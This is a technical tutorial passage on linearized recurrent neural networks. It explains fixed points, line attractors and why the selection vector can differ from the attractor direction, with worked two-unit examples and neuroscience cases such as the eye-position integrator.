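# Selection vectors and line-attractor directions in linearized recurrent networks

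## Recurrent networks, fixed points and the linear approximation

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple units that takes in a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own values back into itself, so its response to an input depends on what came before. Neuroscientists use these networks as models of brain circuits, and engineers use them to process text and other signals. In both settings, the network often has to accumulate evidence, adding up many small pieces before it produces an answer. Near the states where the network comes to rest, a linear system can often describe this accumulation. The linear system has one direction along which a disturbance does not fade, called the attractor direction (ρ), and the network stores its running total along it. The selection vector (s) determines how much of each input is added to that total. The two vectors can point in different directions.

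The values of all the units at one moment make up the hidden state, h. For a network of 100 units this is a list of 100 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and the network's computation is the path that this point traces. In discrete time an update rule moves the point:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, and F stands for all the arithmetic that the network does in one step. In continuous time the rule gives a rate of change instead. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, worked with a standard form of it, which in the present notation reads

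dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + Bx

The matrix W holds the connections between units, B holds the connections from the input, and φ is a function such as tanh that flattens out for large values. The term −h is a leak that makes a unit decay towards zero when it receives no input. In this form, h contains the units' activations (their net inputs before the nonlinearity) and φ(h) contains their activities (the outputs after it).

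A network of two units is enough to show accumulation. Let each unit keep three quarters of its own value and take a quarter of its neighbour's, and let the input reach only the first unit:

a_t = 0.75 a_{t−1} + 0.25 b_{t−1} + x_t

b_t = 0.25 a_{t−1} + 0.75 b_{t−1}

If the network starts at (0, 0) and receives one pulse of size 1, its hidden state goes to (1, 0), then (0.75, 0.25), then (0.625, 0.375), and converges to (0.5, 0.5). After a second pulse, it converges to (1, 1). The network counts pulses and stores the count in both units, although only the first receives the pulses.

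### Fixed points and slow points

That example is linear, so a pulse has the same effect wherever the state is. In a trained network the effect depends on the state, because φ is nonlinear. Sussillo and Barak dealt with this by finding points where the state hardly moves and studying the network near each one separately.

A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input: F(h*, 0) = h*, or dh/dt = 0 in continuous time. Some fixed points attract every nearby state and some repel every nearby state. A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others. One of Sussillo and Barak's toy systems has both attractors and a saddle:

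da/dt = (1 − a²)b,  db/dt = a/2 − b

The states (1, ½) and (−1, −½) are attractors. The state (0, 0) is a saddle, and a trajectory that comes near it leaves towards one attractor or the other. Running the system forwards will find the attractors, and running it backwards would find repellers, but neither finds saddles. So they defined a quantity that any optimiser can minimise, half the squared speed of the state:

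q(h) = ½ |dh/dt|²,  or in discrete time  q(h) = ½ |F(h, 0) − h|²

The function q is zero at fixed points of every kind and positive everywhere else. The search for fixed points adjusts only h, not the weights. One runs the trained network on its task, records the states it passes through, and minimizes q starting from each state in a random sample of them. The search needs many starting states because q has many local minima, and taking them from real trajectories keeps the search in the region that the network uses.

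In Sussillo and Barak's first large example, a network of 1,000 units had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input lines. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three signs. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The remaining 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the saddles were involved in switching between memories, they gradually increased the size of the pulse that causes one such switch. As the pulse grew, the trajectories passed closer to a saddle until the memory flipped, although nobody had designed the network to work this way.

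Often the search ends at a slow point, where q is small but not zero, and for many purposes a slow point is as good as a fixed one. Sussillo and Barak trained another network, of 100 units, to report the average of the last two pulses it had received. A perfect solution would need a plane of fixed points to hold two continuous values. The trained network instead had a sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. They tracked the state's slow drift along this sheet in simulations of 1,000 seconds. A trial took only about 30 seconds, so the state drifted very little during one, and training required nothing more exact.

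The cutoff on q below which a point counts as slow is a matter of choice. The averaging network's slow points had q below 10⁻⁴. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used 10⁻⁸, as does *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) for networks that sort short requests by purpose. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex, with a modified version of *FixedPointFinder*, the toolbox that Golub and Sussillo (2018) released for finding such points. These cutoffs are not strictly comparable, because some of the definitions of q include a factor of ½, some divide by the number of units and some do neither. *Data-Driven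 Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reasonably objects that such thresholds are subjective. It helps to vary the cutoff, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did with similar results, and to compare the leftover drift with the length of a trial.

### Expanding the update rule

Close to a fixed point, let δ be the displacement of the hidden state from h*. A first-order Taylor expansion of F replaces the curved function by its slopes:

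F(h* + δ, x) ≈ F(h*, 0) + Mδ + J_inp x

Because F(h*, 0) is just h*, subtracting h* from both sides leaves a linear rule for the displacement:

δ_t ≈ M δ_{t−1} + i_t,  with i_t = J_inp x_t

The matrix M is the recurrent Jacobian. Its entry in row j and column k is the change in unit j's next value per small change in unit k's present value. The input Jacobian J_inp holds the corresponding slopes for the inputs. Multiplying J_inp by the input gives the effective input, i, which is the immediate change the input causes in the hidden state. For the continuous-time network above, M maps a displacement to a velocity instead of to the next displacement, and it equals −I + W diag(φ′(h*)), where I is the identity matrix and φ′(h*) is the vector of slopes of φ at the fixed point.

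Both Jacobians depend on the fixed point used for the expansion. For example, a single unit with the rule h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t) has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. At 0 the recurrent slope is 2, so a small disturbance doubles at every step. At 0.96 the curve is nearly flat and the recurrent slope is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step. The input slope also falls, from 1 at 0 to about 0.08 at 0.96, so the same small input changes the unit's state about a twelfth as much.

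In the linear approximation, inputs do not interact. An input that pushes the state by i contributes M^k i to the displacement k steps later, and if the network starts at h*, its total displacement is the sum of these contributions. Sussillo and Barak noted that for the expansion to be valid, the linear term must outweigh both the leftover motion at h* and the curvature term that the expansion drops. A true fixed point has no leftover motion, so any small enough displacement meets this condition. Around a slow point, the displacement must be neither too small nor too large. How far the approximation holds in a working network has to be tested empirically, and small errors can accumulate over many steps.

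### Eigenvalues as rates of decay

A push changes over time through repeated multiplication by M. Most vectors change direction when a matrix multiplies them, but a right eigenvector r is only stretched or shrunk: Mr = λr, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A negative λ also flips the vector, and a pair of complex eigenvalues describes a rotation. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together are called a mode.

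In the two-unit network, M has the right eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The pulse (1, 0) is half of the first plus half of the second. After k steps it has become

½ (1, 1) + ½ (0.5)^k (1, −1)

The first part never changes and the second halves at every step, which is why the state ended at (0.5, 0.5). This split was easy to calculate because the two eigenvectors are perpendicular. In general, calculating how much of a push goes into each mode requires a second set of vectors, the left eigenvectors. The selection vector is one of these.

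Along a mode, then, a displacement of size z has size λ^t z after t steps. It fades if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. To turn the eigenvalue into a duration, write the decay as an exponential with time constant τ, the time that the displacement takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its first size. Setting |λ|^t = e^(−t/τ) and taking logarithms gives ln|λ| = −1/τ, and so

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

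| λ | ln λ | τ, in steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1054 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | −0.01005 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | −0.0010005 | 999.5 | 90% |

When an eigenvalue λ is close to 1, its time constant is roughly 1/(1 − λ), so increasing λ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the time constant from about 100 steps to about 1,000. The two eigenvalues look almost the same on a plot, but over a sequence of several hundred steps, a network with the larger one keeps most of the information from the beginning, while a network with the smaller one loses it.

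In continuous time a mode obeys dz/dt = μz, where μ is the eigenvalue of the continuous-time Jacobian. The solution is e^(μt) times the starting value, so a mode with negative μ decays with time constant 1/|μ|, and a mode with μ = 0 holds its value. Sampling the same mode at intervals Δt gives λ = e^(μΔt), which equals 1 exactly when μ is 0. An integrating mode, one that adds up its input and keeps the sum, therefore has an eigenvalue near 1 in discrete time and near 0 in continuous time. Sources also differ in which matrix's eigenvalues they report. Kleinfeld (2022), in *Linear recurrent networks*, like much of the neuroscience literature, works in continuous time but gives the eigenvalues of the weight matrix alone, before subtracting the leak. An integrator then has eigenvalue 1, although the Jacobian's eigenvalue is 0.

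A further toy system of Sussillo and Barak's shows the zero eigenvalue at a slow point:

da/dt = b − (a² + ¼ + c),  db/dt = a − b

For a small positive c, the system has no fixed point, but q has a minimum at (½, ½ + c/2). The Jacobian there has eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue −2 along (1, −1). The paper gives the second eigenvalue as −√2, which is evidently a slip. The state falls quickly towards a line and then drifts slowly along it at a speed proportional to c.

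### The line attractor

If c were zero and the bend in that system disappeared, the drift would stop and every point on the line would be a fixed point. A line attractor is a line of fixed points that the state returns to after being pushed off it. This return is called relaxation. For a line attractor, M has one mode with eigenvalue 1 (0 in continuous time), whose right eigenvector points along the line, and all the other modes decay.

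A well-known example of this idea comes from the study of eye movements. The eye muscles behave rather like springs, so the brain has to keep sending a steady signal to hold the gaze to one side. But the neurons that command a jump of the eyes fire a burst lasting about 100 milliseconds, at a rate that follows the eye's velocity. Some circuit between these neurons and the muscles has to sum velocity into position and then hold the result. Fee, in the MIT lecture *Neural Integrators*, says people can hold their gaze in the dark for 10 to 20 seconds, although a single neuron's response to an input fades in about a tenth of a second. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence for an attractive line of fixed points in the brainstem and cerebellum. Each point corresponds to one horizontal eye position. A burst pushes the state off the line,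 and the state then relaxes to a new point on it.

Positive feedback makes such a line possible by cancelling the leak. For one neuron with time constant τ₀ that excites itself with strength w, this feedback multiplies the leak by 1 − w and lengthens the time constant to τ₀/(1 − w). Kleinfeld calculates that extending the time constant from 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds requires w = 0.99, and that at w = 1.01 the activity grows without limit. Fee estimates that reaching 30 seconds requires a precision of one part in 300 or finer, and counts this among the main criticisms of the model. Seung's answer in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* was that learning tunes the feedback.

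Experiments on goldfish support that answer. Researchers in David Tank's laboratory surrounded a fish with spots of light and, after each jump of its eyes, made the spots drift as though the eyes were slipping back. After about ten minutes, the fish's integrator was unstable: in the dark, its eyes kept moving in the same direction after each jump. The opposite drift made the integrator leaky. According to Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, single neurons in this circuit do not keep firing after a brief injection of current, and drugs that weaken the connections between neurons shorten the circuit's memory, so the network must produce the persistent activity. They consider the evidence strong. Fee is more cautious because no one had yet shown that the connections have the strengths required for an eigenvalue of 1. It is also unclear how the tuning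 first develops. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* reports that there was no earlier account of how the cerebellum could learn it.

Deciding from noisy evidence poses the same problem as holding the eyes still. In a common experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, a few of which move together to the left or right while the rest jitter at random, and has to report the direction. Any single moment provides very little information. But if each moment contributes a small constant signal plus independent noise, then over n moments the summed signal grows n-fold and the noise only √n-fold, so the total becomes more reliable the longer the animal watches. If the sum is leaky, with eigenvalue λ, the signal-to-noise ratio instead levels off at the value that (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted samples would give, which is 19 samples for λ =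 0.9 and 199 for λ = 0.99. A network with only two stable states would do no better, because it can hold a decision but not a degree of belief that later evidence might revise.

Noise pushes the hidden state in every direction, and relaxation toward the line removes all of it except the component along the line. In a network of many units, that component is a small fraction of the noise if the noise is independent across units. It still accumulates, with a variance that grows in proportion to time. *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* attributes the slow wandering of the eyes during steady gaze to this process.

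Trained networks come close to this ideal without reaching it. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), a network that had to remember a location formed an approximate continuous attractor, along which the residual speed was of the order of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. Networks trained on the same task do not always converge on the same arrangement of fixed points, although *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) claims that they do, even when their weights differ widely. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) confirms that networks trained to integrate one of two inputs, depending on context, have consistently formed line attractors, but it also describes a network that learned the task without them. That network's activity did not run along slow points, and none of the fixed points examined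 had a mode that neither grows nor decays.

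## The direction that stores evidence and the direction that admits it

A line attractor can hold a running total, and the selection vector s determines how much each input adds to it. If a pulse pushes the hidden state by i from a point on the line, the state relaxes to another point on the line, a distance s·i from where it started. The lasting displacement is therefore ρ(s·i), where ρ is the unit vector along the line. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, built a theory of flexible decision-making in rats on this result. Their supplement derives it in full, drawing on Seung, on linear algebra textbooks and on Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), who introduced the term "selection vector" in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. The derivation works for any first-order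 differential equation near a line of fixed points, not only for neural networks.

### Deriving the lasting displacement

Unlike the pulse-counting network described earlier, the following two-unit network has eigenvectors that are not perpendicular:

a_t = a_{t−1} − 0.5 b_{t−1}

b_t = 0.5 b_{t−1}

Its matrix M has the right eigenvector (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1, so the line attractor is the a-axis and ρ = (1, 0). The other right eigenvector is (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.5. If a pulse pushes the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8), the state then moves through (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.05). It converges to (0.2, 0), so only 0.2 of the initial displacement of 1 along the line remains.

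To get the general rule, let M have N independent right eigenvectors v_0, v_1, … , v_{N−1}, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ_0, λ_1, … , λ_{N−1}. The slow mode comes first, so v_0 = ρ and λ_0 = 1. All the other eigenvalues have size below 1. Any displacement δ is a unique mixture of these eigenvectors:

δ = e_0 ρ + e_1 v_1 + … + e_{N−1} v_{N−1}

The coefficients e_j are the eigencoordinates of δ. If the eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix V, the mixture is δ = Ve, and multiplying by the inverse of V recovers the coefficients:

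e = V⁻¹δ

The advantage of these coordinates is that they evolve separately, so after t steps without input

e_j(t) = λ_j^t e_j(0)

Pagan and colleagues work in continuous time, but the argument is the same.

A pulse that arrives when the network is at its fixed point places the state at δ(0) = i, so the starting coordinates are e(0) = V⁻¹i. Putting these back into the mixture gives

δ(t) = ρ e_0(0) + Σ_{j≥1} λ_j^t e_j(0) v_j

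Every term in the sum dies away, and ρ e_0(0) is left. The number e_0(0) is the top entry of V⁻¹i, which is the dot product of i with the top row of V⁻¹. That row is the selection vector s, and so

δ(t) → ρ (s·i)

The top row of V⁻¹ is also a left eigenvector of M, as the definition of s requires. Together, the eigenvector equations are MV = VΛ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Multiplying by V⁻¹ on the left and on the right gives V⁻¹M = ΛV⁻¹. The top row of this equation is sᵀM = sᵀ, where sᵀ is s written as a row.

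In the two-unit example, V has the columns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the top row of its inverse is (1, −1). The lasting movement is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which matches the simulation. In the box that summarises the derivation in their main article, Pagan and colleagues describe s as the top row of V. This is a misprint for V⁻¹, and the equation below that sentence is correct. Using the top row of V, which is (1, 0.71) in the example, would predict a lasting movement of 1.57.

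The supplement states that any N-by-N matrix has N right eigenvectors, but some matrices have fewer independent ones. The result still holds for these matrices if the eigenvalue 1 occurs only once and all the others have magnitude below 1, because the rest of the state still decays. A trained network's slow eigenvalue is also rarely exactly 1. When it isn't, e_0 shrinks by a factor λ_0 at every step, and the formula is accurate only after the other modes have faded and while the time since the pulse is short compared with the slow mode's time constant. If several modes are slow, the lasting effect needs one term for each. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write the effect of an input after k steps as a sum over all the modes, then keep only the slowest one for simplicity.

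### A quantity that relaxation leaves unchanged

The same row of V⁻¹ gives the slow coordinate of any state, e_0 = s·δ. Because λ_0 = 1, this coordinate stays constant while no input arrives. In the two-unit example, s·δ is a − b, which equals 0.2 in every state after the pulse (1 − 0.8, 0.6 − 0.4, 0.4 − 0.2, and so on).

If s·δ does not change between inputs, the state can only move perpendicular to s during that time. Mante and colleagues introduced the selection vector through this rule, as the vector perpendicular to every path the state takes as it relaxes back to the line attractor. With two units there is only one such direction, so the path is straight. With more units the path can bend or spiral, but it stays within the flat sheet of states that share one value of s·δ. The state ends up at the single point where that sheet crosses the line attractor, so its destination is known as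 soon as the pulse has arrived.

This also settles what happens when inputs come too quickly for the state to relax between them. Each one raises s·δ by its own s·i at the moment it arrives. After T inputs,

s·δ = s·i_1 + s·i_2 + … + s·i_T

no matter how far the state is from the line. Within the linear approximation, then, s·δ is the exact running total at every moment.

The position of the state along the line, ρ·δ, does not have this property. After a single pulse it is

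ρ·δ(t) = s·i + Σ_{j≥1} λ_j^t e_j(0) (ρ·v_j)

The projection begins at ρ·i and moves towards s·i as the sum fades. In the example it runs 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, approaching 0.2. The integrator in the example is perfect, but someone who recorded only this projection might conclude that it was leaky, because most of the signal disappears within a few steps of the pulse. The signal that disappears comes from the part of the push along the decaying eigenvectors, which the integrator never stores. These transients are absent for every pulse only if all the decaying eigenvectors are perpendicular to ρ, as they are when M is symmetric.

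### A slanted projection onto the line

For a network at rest on its fixed point, M^k i is the displacement k steps after a pulse i. Since this approaches ρ(s·i) for every i, the matrix M^k itself must approach

ρsᵀ

The entry in row j and column k of this matrix is unit j's component of ρ times unit k's component of s. In the example, M has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and its square has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 0.25). The powers of M converge to the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0).

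The limit, ρsᵀ, is a matrix of rank one, so all its outputs lie along a single direction. In a network of 100 units, a pulse has 100 components, which the network eventually reduces to one number, s·i, along ρ. Any pulse perpendicular to s has no lasting effect, and such pulses fill 99 of the 100 dimensions. The matrix is a projection, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing, because the first application has already put the state on the line.

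An orthogonal projection, with matrix ρρᵀ, sends each point to the nearest point on the line, so it would send (1, 0.8) to (1, 0). The network's projection is oblique and moves the state to the line along the directions that decay. In the example, these directions are all parallel to (1, 1), so (1, 0.8) lands at (0.2, 0).

Because V⁻¹V is the identity matrix, the selection vector s, which is the top row of V⁻¹, is perpendicular to every column of V except ρ. Those other columns are the decaying eigenvectors. They completely determine the direction of s, and ρ affects only its length. Two networks can therefore store their totals along the same line but weight the same inputs differently, if they relax to that line along different directions.

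One class of networks shows this very directly. Pagan and colleagues consider recurrent weights of the form W = αβᵀ, where α and β are two vectors. In the linear case the network obeys

dδ/dt = −δ + α(β·δ)

The network takes a weighted sum of its units, using the weights β, and sends the result back to the units in the proportions α. If β·α = 1, this feedback cancels the leak for any state along α, so α points along the line attractor. A state perpendicular to β produces no feedback and leaks away, so β points along the selection vector. Because α and β describe separate parts of the circuit, they need not point in the same direction.

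### The constraint between the two directions

The top-left entry of V⁻¹V = I gives the one condition that links s and ρ:

s·ρ = 1

Under this condition, a push of length 1 along the line stays where it is, as it must if every point on the line is a fixed point. The selection vector therefore can't be perpendicular to the attractor direction. But as Pagan and colleagues stress, a given attractor direction ρ is still compatible with many selection vectors, and a given selection vector s with many attractor directions.

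If θ is the angle between s and ρ, and ρ has length 1, then s·ρ = |s| cos θ, which gives

|s| = 1/cos θ

The selection vector has length 1 when it coincides with ρ and grows longer as the angle between them increases, reaching 1.41 at 45 degrees, 2 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 80 degrees. The next section covers how large the angle is in practice and the disadvantages of a large angle.

The extra length makes sense once s is split into a part along ρ and a part perpendicular to it. Because s·ρ = 1, the part along ρ is always ρ itself. Calling the rest s_⊥,

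s·i = ρ·i + s_⊥·i

The term ρ·i is how far the pulse immediately moves the state along the line. The term s_⊥·i is the additional movement along the line, forwards or backwards, as the state relaxes. In the first example, these terms are 1 and −0.8.

Giving ρ length 1 is a convention. Any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, and doubling ρ halves s, because s·ρ must equal 1, so the product ρ(s·i) stays the same. With ρ of length 1, s·i is a distance in the space of hidden states, in the same units as i, which is why Maheswaranathan and colleagues also give their right eigenvector unit length. The sign of ρ is also a convention. Reversing it reverses s and makes a positive total negative.

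Many numerical routines return left and right eigenvectors with length 1. Dividing such a left eigenvector ℓ by ℓ·ρ gives the selection vector. Without this step, the predicted movement is too small by the factor cos θ and may have the wrong sign. The ranking of inputs at a single fixed point is still correct apart from the sign, but comparisons between fixed points with different θ are incorrect.

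### Three networks that keep the same amount

The supplement to Pagan and colleagues' article illustrates the freedom between the two directions with three pairs of vectors in two dimensions. All three cases use the effective input i = (1, 0.8), which has length 1.28. The attractor direction is different in each:

- ρ = (1, 1)/√2 and s = (1 − 4√2, 5√2 − 1)
- ρ = (1, 0) and s = (1, −1)
- ρ = (1, −1)/√2 and s = (1 + 4√2, 1 − 5√2)/9

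The pair with ρ = (1, 0) belongs to the two-unit network used above. It is simple to check the others by hand. For ρ = (1, 1)/√2, the dot product s·ρ is (1 − 4√2 + 5√2 − 1)/√2 = 1, and s·i is 1 − 4√2 + 4√2 − 0.8 = 0.2. For ρ = (1, −1)/√2, s·ρ is again 1 and s·i is (1 + 0.8)/9 = 0.2. In decimals:

| ρ | Angle between i and ρ | s | Length of s | Movement along ρ at once | Lasting movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
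| (0.71, 0.71) | 6° | (−4.66, 6.07) | 7.65 | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 39° | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 84° | (0.74, −0.67) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

The top and bottom networks in the table keep the same amount of the pulse, although the angle between i and ρ alone would suggest that the top one keeps about nine times as much. In the top network, the input is almost parallel to the line, so nearly the whole push is movement along it, but relaxation then reverses 1.07 of the 1.27. In the bottom network, the input is almost perpendicular to the line, so it causes hardly any movement along it at first, and relaxation adds another 0.06.

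The lasting effect is small in all three cases because i lies close to the decaying direction, so most of the push goes into the decaying mode. The decaying direction is perpendicular to s, so it can be calculated from the table. It is within about 1 degree of i in the top row, 6 in the middle and 9 at the bottom. In the top row, it is also only about 8 degrees from the line attractor, so a push can look like movement along the line even though almost all of it is temporary.

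An input's size predicts its lasting effect no better than its direction relative to the line does. Pagan and colleagues sketch a small input along s that moves the state far along the line, and a large input perpendicular to s that has little effect. In the network with s = (1, −1), the pulse (0.5, −0.5) has length 0.71 and produces a lasting movement of 1 unit. The pulse (3, 3) has length 4.24 and initially moves the state 3 units along the line, but none of that movement lasts.

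Such a case arose in a network that Mante and colleagues trained to judge either motion or colour, depending on context. A pulse's overlap with the line attractor did not predict how far the pulse would finally move the state. In the journal text, they call this counterintuitive and attribute it to non-normal dynamics, meaning that the eigenvectors of the matrix M are not perpendicular.

### Effective input, selection vector, attractor direction and readout vector

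All the vectors in this account have one number per unit, so any two can be compared as directions in the space of hidden states, but not every comparison is meaningful. Their names can also mislead. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, call the left eigenvector of the slowest mode the "input mode" and the right eigenvector the "output mode". Their output mode is the direction in which the network stores the result, and it need not match the weights that produce the network's output.

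| Vector | What it determines | Related terms |
|---|---|---|
| Effective input, i | Where a pulse pushes the state at once | Input vector |
| Selection vector, s | How much of the push lasts | Left eigenvector, input mode |
| Attractor direction, ρ | Where the lasting part lies | Right eigenvector, output mode, choice axis |
| Readout vector, w | How the state turns into an output | Output weights |

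The effective input is the external input x multiplied by the input Jacobian, which can stretch, shrink or turn x before it affects the state. In a network that reads text, using x in place of the effective input is usually an obvious mistake, because x has a different number of components from the hidden state and the product s·x is undefined. In many models of brain circuits, every unit has its own external input, so s·x can be computed. The result looks plausible but is wrong whenever the units differ in how strongly they respond at the fixed point.

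Using ρ instead of s is a more tempting mistake because ρ is much easier to measure. As an animal accumulates evidence, its neural activity moves along the attractor direction, so Pagan and colleagues could estimate this direction, which they call the choice axis, from recordings of rats. They could not observe the selection vector directly. Finding it requires knowing how activity responds to pushes in many directions, including some that may never occur during the task. Replacing s with ρ amounts to assuming that the projection onto the line is perpendicular. In the network with s = (1, −1), this would make the pulse (3, 3) seem six times as important as (0.5, −0.5), but only the smaller pulse has a lasting effect.

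It would also be a poor way to choose inputs for a memory. A pulse of length 1 along ρ leaves a movement of 1, while the same pulse along s leaves a movement of |s|, the most that any direction can give and more than seven times as much in the top row of the table above. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, found a comparable effect in networks of 50 units that had to remember one of six locations. They searched for the starting activity, of limited size, that would make the location easiest to decode at the end of a delay. In networks with symmetric connections, the best starting activity resembled the pattern the network later held, and performance fell when they forced it to be perpendicular to the stored patterns. In networks without the symmetry constraint, the best starting activity was nearly perpendicular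 to the stored pattern, and performance fell when they confined it to the directions used for storage.

Those networks were nonlinear and settled into a separate stable state for each location, so the selection vector of a line attractor describes them only by analogy. But Stroud and colleagues explain the result with linear networks of two neurons, where the description is exact. They also report signs of this kind of loading in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, which is active during such tasks.

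The reverse substitution, using s in place of ρ, leads one to look for the memory in the wrong units. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues explain that left eigenvectors determine how inputs couple to the dynamics, and right eigenvectors determine where in activity space those inputs end up. In the network with ρ = (1, 0) and s = (1, −1), unit b has as much influence on the total as unit a, with the opposite sign. But b returns to zero after every pulse, so an experimenter who recorded from b during a delay would find no trace of the memory and might wrongly conclude that b had no part in forming it.

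The readout vector, w, comes in after all this. Trained networks commonly produce their output as a weighted sum of the units, w·h, and the lasting change that a pulse makes in that output is

(w·ρ)(s·i)

The factor s·i is the amount of the pulse that the network stores, and w·ρ determines how strongly the output depends on that stored amount. A readout w is usable as long as w·ρ is not too close to zero, even if w does not resemble s. After the pulse (1, 0.8) in the two-unit example, the readout (1, 1) gives 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and so on, falling towards 0.2. The readout (1, 0) gives 1, 0.6, 0.4 and so on, also falling towards 0.2. The readout (1, −1), which equals s, gives 0.2 from the start. Long after the last input, all three give nearly the same output. If the network has to answer at any moment, the readout along s is better because transients do not affect it. The readout (0, 1) is orthogonal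 to ρ, so its output falls to zero even though the network still stores the total.

The readout vector w need not point along ρ. The two did line up in the sentiment classifiers of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, but *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes both "aligned" and "oblique" networks. In aligned networks, the readout weights are small and lie among the directions in which activity varies most. In oblique networks, they are large and lie mostly outside those directions, so the small part of the activity that overlaps with them is enough to drive the output. According to *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025), the initial size of the readout weights influences which kind emerges, with larger initial weights leading to a larger angle between the activity and the readout. The angle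 between w and the activity may therefore reflect the network's initial weights, and it is weak evidence about which inputs the network accumulates.

Using w in place of s confuses an input's immediate effect on the output with its lasting effect. With the readout (1, 1), the pulse (0.5, −0.5) does not change the output at first, since w·i = 0. As the state relaxes, the effect grows to 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two, and approaches 1. A method that scored inputs by how much they changed the output on arrival would give this pulse a score of zero, although it adds five times as much to the stored total as (1, 0.8) does.

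## Why the two directions can lie far apart

One connection between two units is enough to put s and ρ almost at right angles. In continuous time, let

da/dt = w b

db/dt = −b

Here w is the strength of the connection from the second unit to the first, not the readout vector. Time is in units of the second unit's time constant. The matrix M has rows (0, w) and (0, −1) and eigenvalues 0 and −1. Any state (a, 0) stays fixed, so ρ = (1, 0). The conditions sᵀM = 0 and s·ρ = 1 then give s = (1, w). With w = 10, the angle θ between s and ρ is about 84 degrees.

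A unit pulse to the second unit, i = (0, 1), has no overlap with ρ. It decays as e^(−t) in the second unit, while the first unit accumulates it:

a(t) = 10 (1 − e^(−t))

The state therefore settles 10 units along the line, the distance given by s·i. The same pulse to the first unit would move the state by 1 immediately and no further.

A puck sliding on a table with friction obeys the same equations, with a as its position and b as its velocity. A kick at first changes only the velocity, but it also changes where the puck comes to rest. Measuring velocity in different units would change w, so the angle between the two directions also depends on which variables describe the state.

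### Normal and non-normal matrices

A matrix M is normal if MMᵀ = MᵀM, which is equivalent to having a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Symmetric matrices are normal, and because they equal their own transpose, transposing sᵀM = 0 gives Ms = 0, so s is a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. A line attractor has only one such direction, so s is parallel to ρ, and s·ρ = 1 then makes them equal. s also equals ρ for normal matrices that are not symmetric, such as those whose decaying modes rotate, because their decaying eigenvectors, which determine the direction of s, are all perpendicular to ρ.

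In the example, MMᵀ has rows (w², −w) and (−w, 1), while MᵀM has rows (0, 0) and (0, w² + 1). These agree only if w = 0, so any connection between the units makes the matrix non-normal. But the eigenvalues are 0 and −1 for every w, so a plot of them doesn't show the angle between the two directions. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) says that a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues have equivalent long-term effects on an input but may have very different short-term effects. This is true of rates of growth and decay, but in an integrator the amounts differ permanently. A unit pulse to the second unit leaves nothing if w = 0 and 10 if w = 10.

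The example is less special than it looks. For any line attractor in two dimensions, draw one axis along ρ and the other perpendicular to it. Because Mρ = 0, the first column of M is zero in these axes, and M has rows (0, w) and (0, −k), where k is the rate at which the state returns to the line. Then s = (1, w/k), and for positive w

tan θ = w/k

The two directions lie far apart if a displacement off the line pushes the state strongly along it or decays slowly. In a larger network, many weak pushes can produce the same angle as one strong push. If 100 perpendicular directions each decay at rate 1 and each push the state along the line with strength 1, then tan θ = √100 = 10, and the angle is again 84 degrees.

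These one-way connections run between patterns of activity, so they can exist in a network whose units are all connected in both directions. Goldman (2009), in *Memory without feedback in a neural network*, used hidden chains of this kind to explain how a network can hold a memory for longer than its units do. Murphy and Miller (2009), in *Balanced amplification*, described a version for cortex, in which a small excess of excitation over inhibition briefly increases both. Stroud and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the most effective input direction in a randomly connected linear network becomes closer to perpendicular to the stored pattern as the network grows, unless the connections are symmetric.

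### How common non-normality is

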